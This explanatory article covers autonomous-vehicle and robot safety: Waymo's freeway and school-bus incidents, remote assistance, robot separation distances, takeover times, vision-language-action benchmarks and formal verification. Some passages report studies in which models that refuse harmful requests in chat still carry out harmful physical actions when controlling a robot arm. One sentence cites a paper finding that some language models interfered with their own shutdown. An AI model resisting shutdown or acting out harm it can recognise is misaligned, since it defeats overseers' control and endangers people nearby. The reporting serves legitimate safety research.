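The cars started driving into closures again in the autumn. On November 5, three entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or hold back the traffic behind them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down.

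On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the restriction covers Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and public service. The order became public on November 17, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. The pause affected the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Before its driverless cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show the DMV that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

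Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that each appears to cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The closed-lane documents list eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo had no software fix for the closed-lane problem by late November, so it was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

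The three incidents on November 9 came after both the Route 101 entries and the traffic break, so Waymo's cars were still using freeways, whereas in May the company had restricted their freeway use within a day. It called the autumn episodes "largely isolated incidents" and reported no collisions or injuries in any closed lane. The published figures omit closures that the cars handled correctly, so they do not give a failure rate. But seven cars entering closed lanes on one day in May looks more like a common-cause failure than seven unrelated mistakes. Waymo's low overall crash rate does not show that its cars handle closed lanes safely, because closed lanes make up very little of the distance they drive.

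### A command the car can no longer see

The hand-signal recall followed a collision at an intersection. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, before it filed the recall.

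A human driver whom a traffic officer has told to wait keeps waiting when a bus passes between them. Software that responds only to signals it can currently detect treats the command as over. Designers can make it store the command, but must then decide for how long. If that time is too short, the car sets off into cross traffic, and if it is too long, the car blocks the intersection after the officer has left. A better rule might keep the car stopped until it detects that the officer has released it or gone, and have it request help if neither happens.

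In a traffic break, an officer weaves a patrol car slowly across the lanes to signal that everyone behind should stay there. Software might treat the patrol car as a slow vehicle with free space beside it. Waymo has not explained publicly how its car interpreted the patrol vehicles.

California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes rules, approved in April 2026, that partly avoid the need for vehicles to read gestures. The rules let emergency officials send a company an electronic boundary and have its fleet leave or avoid the area within two minutes. This should work well for a large fire, but it is less useful to an officer who needs one car to stop immediately.

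### The school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and drivers must stop and wait until the arm goes back in. Waymo's cars often stopped but then set off too early.

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cause was a conflict between two subgoals. The cars were designed to wait for school buses, but also to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. While waiting for a bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path. This feature had not caused the behaviour before a software release of August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. The new predictions led the software to classify the car as blocking the bus. A change to one component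 therefore made an older one dangerous, and testing only the accuracy of the new predictions might not have revealed the problem.

Waymo installed a fix on all affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, 2025, and filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. By then the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and asked the company to stop driving at times when children usually got on or off buses. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), who directs the defects office at NHTSA, asked Waymo whether it would do so.

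The violations continued, and on November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

That doesn't prove the fix did nothing. The faulty release reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, only two months before the fix, and the period since the fix is much longer, so most incidents could fall in it even if the rate had dropped sharply. NHTSA has not published the totals that would settle this, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but a citation requires somebody to record and report the violation,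 and schools close for much of the summer.

Human drivers pass stopped buses too. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, relays reports of thousands of stop-arm violations in Austin in one school year, the vast majority by human drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at human violation rates before deciding on its recall. Those rates help in judging how much risk the robotaxis add, but they don't explain why a car that had already stopped would set off again, which in at least one case happened because of a person.

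### Asking a human and getting the wrong answer

On January 12, 2026, about two months after the fix, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the incident from video and described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

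Here the car had done the safe thing before it contacted a human agent, and the agent's answer made it less safe. This is a counterexample to the common argument that a human in the loop makes an autonomous system safe. The November software fix probably could not have prevented the incident, since it addressed cases where the car moves off without human input. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause or explained why the agent answered as they did.

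How much a human check helps depends on what the system does with the answer. Suppose the car's software misses an active stop arm 2 times in 100 and a remote agent misses one 1 time in 100. If the agent's answer always decides, the car will pass 1 in 100 buses with active stop arms. If the car may move only when both judge the signals to be off, and their mistakes are independent, it will pass 1 in 5,000. In practice the benefit would be smaller because the agent relies on the car's cameras. Requiring agreement would also keep cars waiting longer behind buses with faulty lights and could add to a backlog of requests like the one during the San Francisco blackout.

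Robotaxi companies say they already have some protection of this kind. Senator Ed Markey asked seven of them about remote assistance, and all seven claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office concluded that the NTSB's Austin investigation casts doubt on this claim. A car can reject advice only if it has independent evidence that the advice is wrong, and it may have none when it needs a person to identify what its sensors are showing.

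Connection speed was probably not the problem. Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports that a message typically takes about 0.15 seconds to travel one way between a car and an American support centre, and 0.25 seconds when the centre is abroad. A person needs much longer to understand an unfamiliar scene.

Remote staff are more useful when the car has stopped somewhere safe and there is time to think. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB investigators found that a remote agent in Michigan called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. No agent could have prevented the collision, because the child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV.

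### How much room a robot needs

A factory robot can protect people without interpreting their gestures or asking anyone for advice. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure how close the nearest person is, and the robot slows down or stops before they can reach it while it is moving. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, came out in a new edition in 2025. The edition takes in this method from an earlier technical specification, ISO/TS 15066 (2016), whose required separation is a sum of distances:

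S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

- v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person.
- T_r is the time the system takes to react, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop.
- B is the distance the robot travels while braking.
- C allows for a hand or arm that reaches ahead of the part of the body the sensor detects.
- Z allows for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

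Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the usual assumption for someone walking, and the robot moves towards them at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 s, and the robot then takes 0.4 s and 0.2 m to stop. Measurement error adds 0.1 m, and the sensors can detect an outstretched arm, so C is zero.

S = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 = 1.2 m

The person accounts for 0.8 m of this, because they keep walking during the whole half second. A rule based only on the robot's braking distance would be far too short. Small changes in the assumptions also make a large difference:

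| Change to the example | Required separation |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 m |
| The robot moves at 0.25 m/s and brakes equally hard | 0.46 m |
| The system takes 0.3 s to react | 1.72 m |
| The person runs at 3 m/s | 1.90 m |
| A scanner 20 cm above the floor detects only legs | 2.32 m |

The last row uses a formula from the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, a related standard since revised. The formula adds 1.12 m for the arm that such a scanner cannot detect. A busy network could cause the slow reaction in the third row if the sensor and the robot's controller communicate over one, and every extra tenth of a second adds 26 cm to the required distance. The second row shows why a robot should slow down as a person approaches instead of running at full speed until it has to stop. A slowed robot can keep working with someone half a metre away.

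The calculation guarantees only that the robot will stop before the person reaches it. The person can still walk into the stationary arm and may be hurt if it is holding something sharp. The 2025 edition therefore treats collaboration as a property of the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece, and no longer of the robot alone.

The calculation also fails when someone first becomes visible at less than the required distance. The Santa Monica collision was similar. The car was travelling at 17 mph when the child ran out. Assuming a half-second reaction time and hard braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 8 metres to stop from that speed, but less than 4 from 10 mph. A car passing double-parked vehicles near a school therefore has to choose a speed that would let it stop for a child it hasn't yet detected. The child had only minor injuries, and federal investigators are still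 examining whether the car drove cautiously enough.

### How long a person needs to take over

Some designs leave the hardest moments to a human driver who has been doing little or nothing. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers respond when they have to take over. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or looking away from the road, and faster when the situation was urgent. Response times also varied more in conditions with longer averages, so a system that allows only the average time will leave many drivers too little.

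A car at 65 mph travels about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and almost 600 metres in 20 seconds. Most of the experiments took place in simulators, where participants knew that researchers were studying their driving. People may respond more slowly on a routine commute after many uneventful trips.

A driver may also take hold of the wheel before understanding the traffic. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct what they had seen. Their memory of the other cars' positions stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their judgement of the cars' speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. A remote agent who opens a video feed from a stopped robotaxi similarly starts without having seen the preceding minutes.

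Weaver and DeLucia (2022), in a meta-analysis of takeover performance, found that doing other tasks can delay drivers in taking over and make them do it less well. The usual reminders do not ensure that drivers keep watching the road. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, published a study of 14 people who drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot over a month. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. Many of these came when a driver had a hand on the wheel but hadn't moved the wheel enough for the sensor to detect. Warnings that escalated past the first reminder became less common after the first week, apparently because the drivers had learned, for the most part, how to satisfy the sensor. They kept looking away and doing other things.

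UN Regulation 157, an international rule for automated lane keeping, gives the driver at least 10 seconds after a request to take over before the car normally begins to stop by itself. That is comfortably longer than the average takeover time Zhang and colleagues found. But in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers who could choose their own moment took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. The slowest drivers might have been faster in an emergency, but their times suggest that 10 seconds is too short for some people to take over comfortably. A driver who has fallen asleep may not respond at all. The car therefore needs a fallback that works without the driver, and on a freeway it has to be able to tell whether the lane it is about to stop in is closed and has people working in it.

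## What changes when a language model chooses the actions?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Developers build it on a model already trained on large amounts of images and text, so it can respond to objects and phrases that no engineer listed, which could help in scenes nobody planned for. But it has turned out that a model able to recognise a hazard can't necessarily avoid it.

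### From pictures to movements

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put a bowl on a plate. The VLA receives the instruction, the latest camera images and usually the positions of the arm's joints. In *CogACT2* (2026), a recent design, a vision-language model encodes the images and words as lists of numbers, and a second network converts these into movements. The output is usually an action chunk, a short sequence of commands. Each command might have seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one to open or close it. The robot carries out the commands, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

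Models produce these numbers in different ways. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into bins and predicts a bin for one number at a time, much as a chatbot predicts words. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, starts with random numbers and adjusts them in steps until they form a plausible movement.

VLAs learn mostly by imitating demonstrations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, measure how far a predicted chunk is from a demonstrated one as

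ℓ = (1/Hd) Σₖ Σⱼ |âₖⱼ − aₖⱼ|

where H is the number of commands in the chunk, d is the number of values in each command, a is a demonstrated value and â is the prediction. Training makes ℓ smaller. Nothing in the formula refers to harm, so a model learns not to hand a knife to a baby only if its demonstrations teach that.

A conventional planner has an explicit goal and explicit rules. For example, the rule A(x(t)) ∩ O = ∅ at every time t means that the space the robot fills at position x(t) never overlaps the obstacles O. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a planner that follows this rule with π0.5, a successor to π0, on simulated tasks near a human hand. The planner succeeded 87.0% of the time with no collisions, while π0.5 succeeded 51.3% of the time and collided in 10.0% of runs. The planner had an advantage because the simulator gave it the obstacles' exact positions.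 But engineers can also read and check its rule. In a VLA such as π0.5, a person still assigns the goal, but the steps towards it come from millions of learned numbers that nobody can read as rules.

Some researchers leave out the specialised network and have a general-purpose model choose the movements. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way on 42 tasks. Astra ranked above 40 public robot policies, although its average success rate was only 22%. Unsafe actions halted the trials on a real robot.

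### The same movement, safe and unsafe

The formula for a factory robot's separation distance covers speeds and reaction times, but not what the robot is carrying or why. In a home, much of the danger depends on these. The same movement that safely hands a baby a toy would be dangerous with a knife. Semantic safety means avoiding actions that are dangerous because of what the objects, the instruction and the setting mean.

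A robot's safety is hard to measure, because a clumsy robot that drops a knife looks as safe as one that refuses to pick it up. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with pairs of simulated scenes. The scenes in each pair have the same layout and starting conditions and require the same skill, but the objects' roles and the matching words differ. In one pair, the task is to put a power bank on a tray in one scene and on a stove in the other. A robot that can do the first task can probably do the second, so if it doesn't put the power bank on the stove, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

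Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks and tested them on ten pairs. They also recorded how often a robot got to the brink of harm, for example by bringing a metal utensil up to a socket. Averaged over the ten pairs, the results were:

| Model | Completed the safe task | Completed the harmful task | Reached the brink of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
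| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% |

Early in training, the models completed almost none of the tasks, safe or harmful, and both completion rates then rose together. The last column suggests that clumsiness prevented much of the remaining harm. π0 came close to causing harm in 61% of harmful scenes but completed the harm in only 33%.

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a kind of runtime monitor, a separate vision-language model that could keep the robot from moving. It flagged 83% of hazardous scenes and 14% of harmless ones. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in the test but no property hazards, so it would have let the robot throw away someone's valuables.

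The second remedy added an equal number of refusal examples to the training data. In these examples, the arm approaches the objects and then returns to its resting position. π0's rate of completed harm fell from 33% to 4%, while its success on safe tasks stayed at 36%. VLA-Adapter's harm rate fell from 22% to 1%. Most of the remaining failures were in pairs whose safe and harmful versions look alike, such as handing things to a baby. Chen and colleagues generated the refusals from the same kinds of scenes they used for testing, so the results don't show that a robot would refuse a hazard missing from its training.

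π0 was then tested on a real arm, with 100 trials per instruction, a soft mannequin in place of the baby and a disconnected power strip. Without refusal training, it completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the harmful ones. After refusal training, it completed 47.4% of the safe tasks and 0.4% of the harmful ones. Both the harmful behavior and the effect of the training carried over from simulation, at least for these five groups of tasks.

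### Collisions in unfamiliar scenes

Cui and colleagues focus on physical accidents. They trained eight vision-language-action models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations and tested them in simulation on grasping objects safely, working beside a person, and avoiding both clutter and hands. A run counts as a success only if the robot finishes the task without breaking a safety rule. The hardest level uses conditions absent from the demonstrations, such as objects lying at unfamiliar angles.

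| Model | Average over all physical tests | Grasping, familiar poses | Grasping, unfamiliar angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| π0 | 15% | 35% | 11% |
| UniVLA | 30% | 37% | 11% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 53% | 57% | 13% |
| VLA-JEPA | 53% | 61% | 17% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 54% | 50% | 1% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 57% | 65% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 64% | 79% | 35% |

Cui and colleagues describe a tension between generalization and safety, in which a robot may still do its task in a new scene but do it less safely. When they rearranged the objects on a table, π0.5's collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3%. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have missed the increase, because that rate barely changed, from 58.0% to 56.3%. Other changes, such as a new camera angle or a noisy image, raised the collision rate to at most 4.7%.

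More demonstrations improved both safety and task success, so the two are not a strict trade-off. When Cui and colleagues increased the demonstrations from 50 to 500 per task, π0.5's collision rate in the hardest hand-avoidance tests fell from 12.7% to 10.0% and its success rate rose from 48.9% to 51.3%. OpenVLA-OFT's collision rate fell from 20.0% to 11.7%. In many of the remaining failures, the robot avoided a collision but hesitated until time ran out or picked up the wrong object.

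Cui and colleagues ran the benchmark's semantic tests on two other models, not on these eight. The two models only judged instructions and did not move anything. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly harmful instructions but only 20% of those with a subtle trap. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56% and 36%, respectively.

### Safer, or only better at doing harm?

Practice with collision-free movements seems to make collisions rarer, but it doesn't seem to teach a robot which tasks to refuse. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested robots in 91 simulated household scenes where carrying out the instruction would cause harm, such as closing a microwave door on a cat. After further training on harmless tasks, the harm rates of three VLAs rose, from 19.0% to 34.6% for π0.5, from 2.0% to 13.8% for π0 and from 1.1% to 11.0% for OpenVLA.

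Among the general-purpose models tested in the same scenes, harm didn't rise or fall steadily with capability. Qwen3-VL-235B caused harm in only 3% of runs, mainly because it failed at the task in 94%. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were more capable but rarely refused, and they caused harm in 67% and 70% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each refused 72% of the time and caused harm in 26% and 24%. These two results are the best evidence that stronger models can be safer. But two other leading models, GPT-6 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.7, caused harm in 39% and 47%, so capability alone doesn't explain the difference. The developers' safety training may account for part of it.

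*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested robots on tasks that can be done safely with care. In one, the robot has to move a coffee can that is holding up a bottle. Across four robot policies, about 71% of successful runs broke a safety condition. The most capable policy, Cosmos3, succeeded about five times as often as the least capable, GR00T N1.7, but 71% of its successes were unsafe, compared with 79% for GR00T. Cosmos3 therefore had more safe successes than GR00T, but also many more unsafe ones. When the instruction described the specific hazard, safe successes fell from 10% of all runs to 6%, because the robots completed fewer tasks.

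### Refusing in words but not in motion

A vision-language-action model (VLA) that outputs only movements can refuse an instruction only by staying still. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tested thirteen policies on hazardous instructions, and ten model families never stayed still by its strictest criterion, which counts even a tiny, harmless movement as unsafe.

Developers train general-purpose models to refuse harmful requests in conversation. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested whether those refusals carry over to a real two-armed robot. Their five tasks included putting a can of compressed air on a burner and stabbing a baby doll. Six models refused 72% of the requests when a user asked for written instructions, but only 18% of 612 real trials in which they chose the gripper's movements. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused every request for written instructions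 but none of its real trials. In matching simulations, the six models refused 19% of trials, close to the real rate. Simulation was less accurate for three models that set the angles of the arm's joints directly, which refused 41% of real trials and 31% of simulated ones.

Requests to stab the doll drew the most refusals, 70 in 118 trials, although stabbing a doll injures nobody. The models refused to heat the can or put a lithium power bank in water in only 8 of 254 trials. Misidentified objects explain some of this, since two models described the doll as a bag, but not all of it. When Sun and colleagues gave the models a list of the objects, the models refused 51 of 70 written requests to heat the can. When they had the same list but were controlling the simulated arm, they never refused.

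In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a small real robot arm through three hazardous tasks, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. It attempted the task in all 15 trials and completed it in four. Grover then showed the model the starting pictures from the same trials and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15, and it accepted all 15 harmless instructions. Grover suggests that the control loop is part of the cause, because it repeatedly prompts the model for the next movement towards the goal without prompting it to decide whether to pursue the goal.

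Asking that question before the robot moves takes little effort and looks promising. However, Grover tried it only on recorded pictures, and with 15 refusals out of 15, the true refusal rate could still be about 80%. Asking beforehand also can't catch a hazard that appears later, such as a child entering the kitchen after the robot has started. Models also don't always act on risks they can identify when asked. In Chang and colleagues' tests, ten of the twelve general-purpose models called more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky, but only two refused more than 70% of them while controlling the robot.

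### Stopping halfway

When the child comes in, the robot has to abandon a task it has already begun. Liu and colleagues tested this in simulation by letting an ordinary VLA start a forbidden task and then handing control to a version trained not to do it. Some of these versions never turned on the stove when they started from the usual position, but always did when they took over halfway through the task. In another task, some versions didn't place a bottle, as intended, but dropped it.

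Liu and colleagues therefore trained a VLA to hold still at every stage of the forbidden task while continuing to train it on the permitted ones. After a takeover, it completed the forbidden task in 1.3% of runs, compared with 99.7% for the original model, and dropped nothing. The training works only where holding still is a suitable fallback, which it would not be for an arm already holding a towel over a lit burner.

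*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that some language models interfered with their own shutdown in tests. The explanation is disputed. A robot's emergency stop should therefore work whether or not the model cooperates. In Chen and colleagues' real-robot trials, a supervisor always had an emergency stop within reach, but a household robot will often work with nobody nearby to press one.

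## Can its safety be proved before it is put to use?

A robot that passes a hundred trials may fail the next one, because tests cover only the situations somebody set up. Formal verification aims to cover every situation. It needs a model of the system, a property written in logic, and a way to show that the property holds in every possible run of the model. In model checking, software explores all of these runs. In theorem proving, a person or a program writes a proof, and a trusted program checks each step.

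### Eight cases and one bug

Suppose a warehouse robot can have three beliefs: that a person is near, that the path is clear and that it is running late. It chooses its speed by going down a list and following the first rule that applies:

1. If it is late and the path is clear, move fast.
2. If a person is near, move slowly.
3. If the path is clear, move at normal speed.
4. Otherwise, stop.

The safety property is that if the robot believes a person is near, it never chooses to move fast:

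□(B near → ¬ choose fast)

The box means "at every moment", B means "the robot believes", the arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". Three beliefs give eight combinations, few enough to check by hand.

| Person near | Path clear | Late | Choice | Choice with rule 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | **Fast** | Slow |
| Yes | Yes | No | Slow | Slow |
| Yes | No | Yes | Slow | Slow |
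| Yes | No | No | Slow | Slow |
| No | Yes | Yes | Fast | Fast |
| No | Yes | No | Normal | Normal |
| No | No | Yes | Stop | Stop |
| No | No | No | Stop | Stop |

The property fails in the first row. A model checker would report a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to the violation. Moving rule 2 to the top fixes this, and because the rows cover every combination, the property then always holds. Someone who had tested the original robot around people, but never when it was late, would have found nothing wrong.

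The corrected robot still moves forward slowly when a person is near and the path is blocked. The check allows this because the property only rules out moving fast. A robot that never moved would also pass. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an air traffic control system that avoids conflicts by grounding every aircraft. Engineers therefore also state what the system must eventually do, such as move when it believes the path is clear and nobody is near.

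Each extra belief doubles the number of combinations, so 20 beliefs give about a million and 40 give about a trillion. The order of events also matters. If a person appears just after the robot has chosen to move fast, the robot will be moving fast near a person without having broken the property. Ruling that out requires a second property, such as the robot slowing down within 0.2 seconds, and a checker that can handle time.

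### Proving what it will choose

A proof that an autonomous system never causes harm would need an accurate model of its environment, which nobody has. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) therefore proves what the system will choose, given what it believes. It checks □B¬bad, "the system always believes that nothing bad is happening", rather than □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens". Other evidence is needed to show what the system's choices do in the world.

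The method requires a decision-maker that is separate from the software that steers and brakes. This decision-maker is a program with beliefs, goals and plans. Each plan lists actions and the beliefs and goals that must be present before the program may take them. Another component turns measurements into beliefs, so that a distance of 1.8 metres might become "a person is near". The model checker runs the decision-making program itself with every combination of incoming information. Some of those combinations may never occur, but including them means that the result doesn't depend on how the world behaves.

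An explicit program also records why the system acted. Fisher and colleagues contrast a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds because it predicts that this will avoid an accident. The two cars may drive identically, but they need different repairs, and the second may need none.

A check like this might have caught the conflict between waiting for a school bus and not blocking it, which made Waymo's cars set off too early after a software update. A model checker would have tried the beliefs "the stop arm is out" and "the car is blocking the bus" together, even if the old software never produced both at once, and could have reported the conflict before the update made it common. This assumes that the decision-maker consists of explicit rules, which may not be true of much of today's driving software.

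### Twelve hours for one vehicle

Kamali, Dennis and colleagues applied the method to a connected system in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016). In a platoon, a professional driver leads and other vehicles follow automatically, about 5 metres apart. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader, which has another vehicle open a gap of about 17 metres and then approves the request. The joining driver changes lane manually. The vehicle then controls its own speed and, once it is within 20 metres of the one in front, its own steering.

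Kamali and colleagues proved properties much like the warehouse robot's. For example, if a vehicle never believes it has the leader's agreement, it never starts to change lanes, and if it never believes it is close enough, it never switches on automatic steering. Checking one vehicle's decision-making program took around 12 hours.

That checker could not handle time, so they built a simpler model with clocks, containing a leader and three followers. A second tool verified the model's properties in less than 3 seconds. It showed, for instance, that a completed joining manoeuvre takes between 50 and 90 seconds if vehicles always adjust their spacing on time. A short theorem shows that both sets of results hold for the whole platoon, because no property involved both beliefs and time.

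The verified program lacked two procedures for late messages. One keeps the platoon safe through a temporary delay, and the other dissolves the platoon if the delay continues. When Kamali and colleagues added these procedures, the checker could no longer verify any property. The proof therefore did not cover the fallback for a failing network, one of the most important parts of a connected system. The robotaxis that stopped on Wuhan's roads may have lacked a good fallback of this kind.

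Computers are faster now than in 2016, but the number of combinations still doubles with each added belief. In *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018) added reasoning about which stretch of road each vehicle needs, and still described checking decisions as resource-heavy. Researchers have verified similar decision-makers for pilotless aircraft and underwater vehicles, according to *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018).

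### Reactions, rules and principles

Certification is an independent body's decision that a system complies with the regulations. Fisher and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers for certification, because different kinds of evidence suit each layer. Their examples come from aviation, and the table adds a robotaxi.

| Layer | Aviation | Robotaxi | Suitable evidence before use |
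|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Autopilot | Braking, staying in lane | Mathematical analysis of the controls, theorem proving, simulation, physical tests |
| Rules | Rules of the air | Waiting for a school bus | Model checking, theorem proving, automated searches for bugs in the code, tests |
| Principles | Airmanship | Deciding whether to cross the centre line to pass an obstacle | Mostly model checking of the decision-making program |

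The rules layer covers normal operation, and the principles layer decides when to break a rule. If a drone is about to crash and can either enter a forbidden but unpopulated area or obey the boundary and come down among people, it should break the rule. A proof can show that the drone always ranks people above boundaries, but not that the designers chose the right ranking. This layer has the least evidence behind it, and Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing it.

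Someone also has to write the rules in a form a checker can use. Existing standards are in ordinary language and rely on a human operator's common sense. Fisher and colleagues suggest starting from what people must show to get a licence, then adding what examiners take for granted. For example, no regulation requires a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft still has both wings, but the rules for an autonomous system may have to include that check.

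### What the proof leaves out

In Austin, a Waymo car passed a loading school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. A program could make the same mistake even if it were proved never to pass a school bus it had classified as loading. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian had misclassified the collision, so it may also have followed its rules correctly.

If the warehouse robot comes near people 1,000 times a day and fails to detect them 1 time in 10,000, it may speed past somebody about once every ten days even if its decision rules are perfect, and a stronger proof about its choices would not make these failures less frequent.

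The list of beliefs can also be incomplete. If none of a car's possible beliefs represents a police traffic break, the checker can try every combination of them and still never test that situation. The model of the surroundings may be wrong too. For example, the platoon's timing result fails if a vehicle needs longer than expected to open a gap on a wet road.

Luckcuck uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between such models and the world, but also cites evidence that even crude models are useful. A low-fidelity simulation could reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs that appeared in a robot's field test. But engineers already knew about those bugs, and finding an unknown bug in simulation is harder than reproducing a known one.

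When a system has learned components, engineers have to decide what to prove about them. For a neural network, they can sometimes prove that its outputs stay within limits for a specified range of inputs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) cites work that verified learned controllers, including one for emergency braking, together with a model of the machine they control. Perception is more difficult because safety rules refer to pedestrians and cones, while a camera produces pixels, and nobody has a formula for which pixels show a pedestrian. A robot controlled directly by a vision-language-action model has no readable beliefs or plans, so the method of Dennis and colleagues can't be applied to it directly.

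Some changes during use require a new safety check, and others don't. If a thermostat learns that a household likes 23°C, a proof that it never lets the house fall below 16°C can still hold, provided that the checker covered every preference it might learn. If the thermostat learns a new plan, or an update changes its rules, someone has to check it again. Zheng and colleagues would limit this repeated work by giving each component a contract that states what it assumes and guarantees. If an updated component still meets its contract, the whole system need not be checked again.

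Supporters of verification reply that a proof shows what remains uncertain. Dennis and colleagues want the assumptions about the world to be as explicit as possible, so that users can see what a guarantee depends on. If the verified warehouse robot speeds past someone, investigators can examine its sensors, timing and controls without rechecking its rules.

This reply holds only for assumptions that somebody has listed. It doesn't cover the missing concept of a traffic break, because nothing in the proof points to it. Knowing where the doubt lies also doesn't reduce it. Waymo's first recall over construction zones involved missed zones and wrong priorities. A proof might have exposed the wrong priorities but not the missed zones. Waymo has not published how many incidents each fault caused, so outsiders can't tell how much risk a proof would have removed.

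Sifakis and Harel (2022) are more sceptical. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, they argue that autonomous systems are too complex for traditional model-based methods, and that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate a whole system. This conflicts less than it seems to with the work of Dennis and colleagues, who claim to verify only the decision-maker. Sifakis and Harel favour designs that combine learned components with model-based ones. A proof is probably worth the effort for a short list of rules whose violation could kill someone, as long as nobody presents it as a proof that the vehicle is safe.

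### What engineers have verified at realistic size

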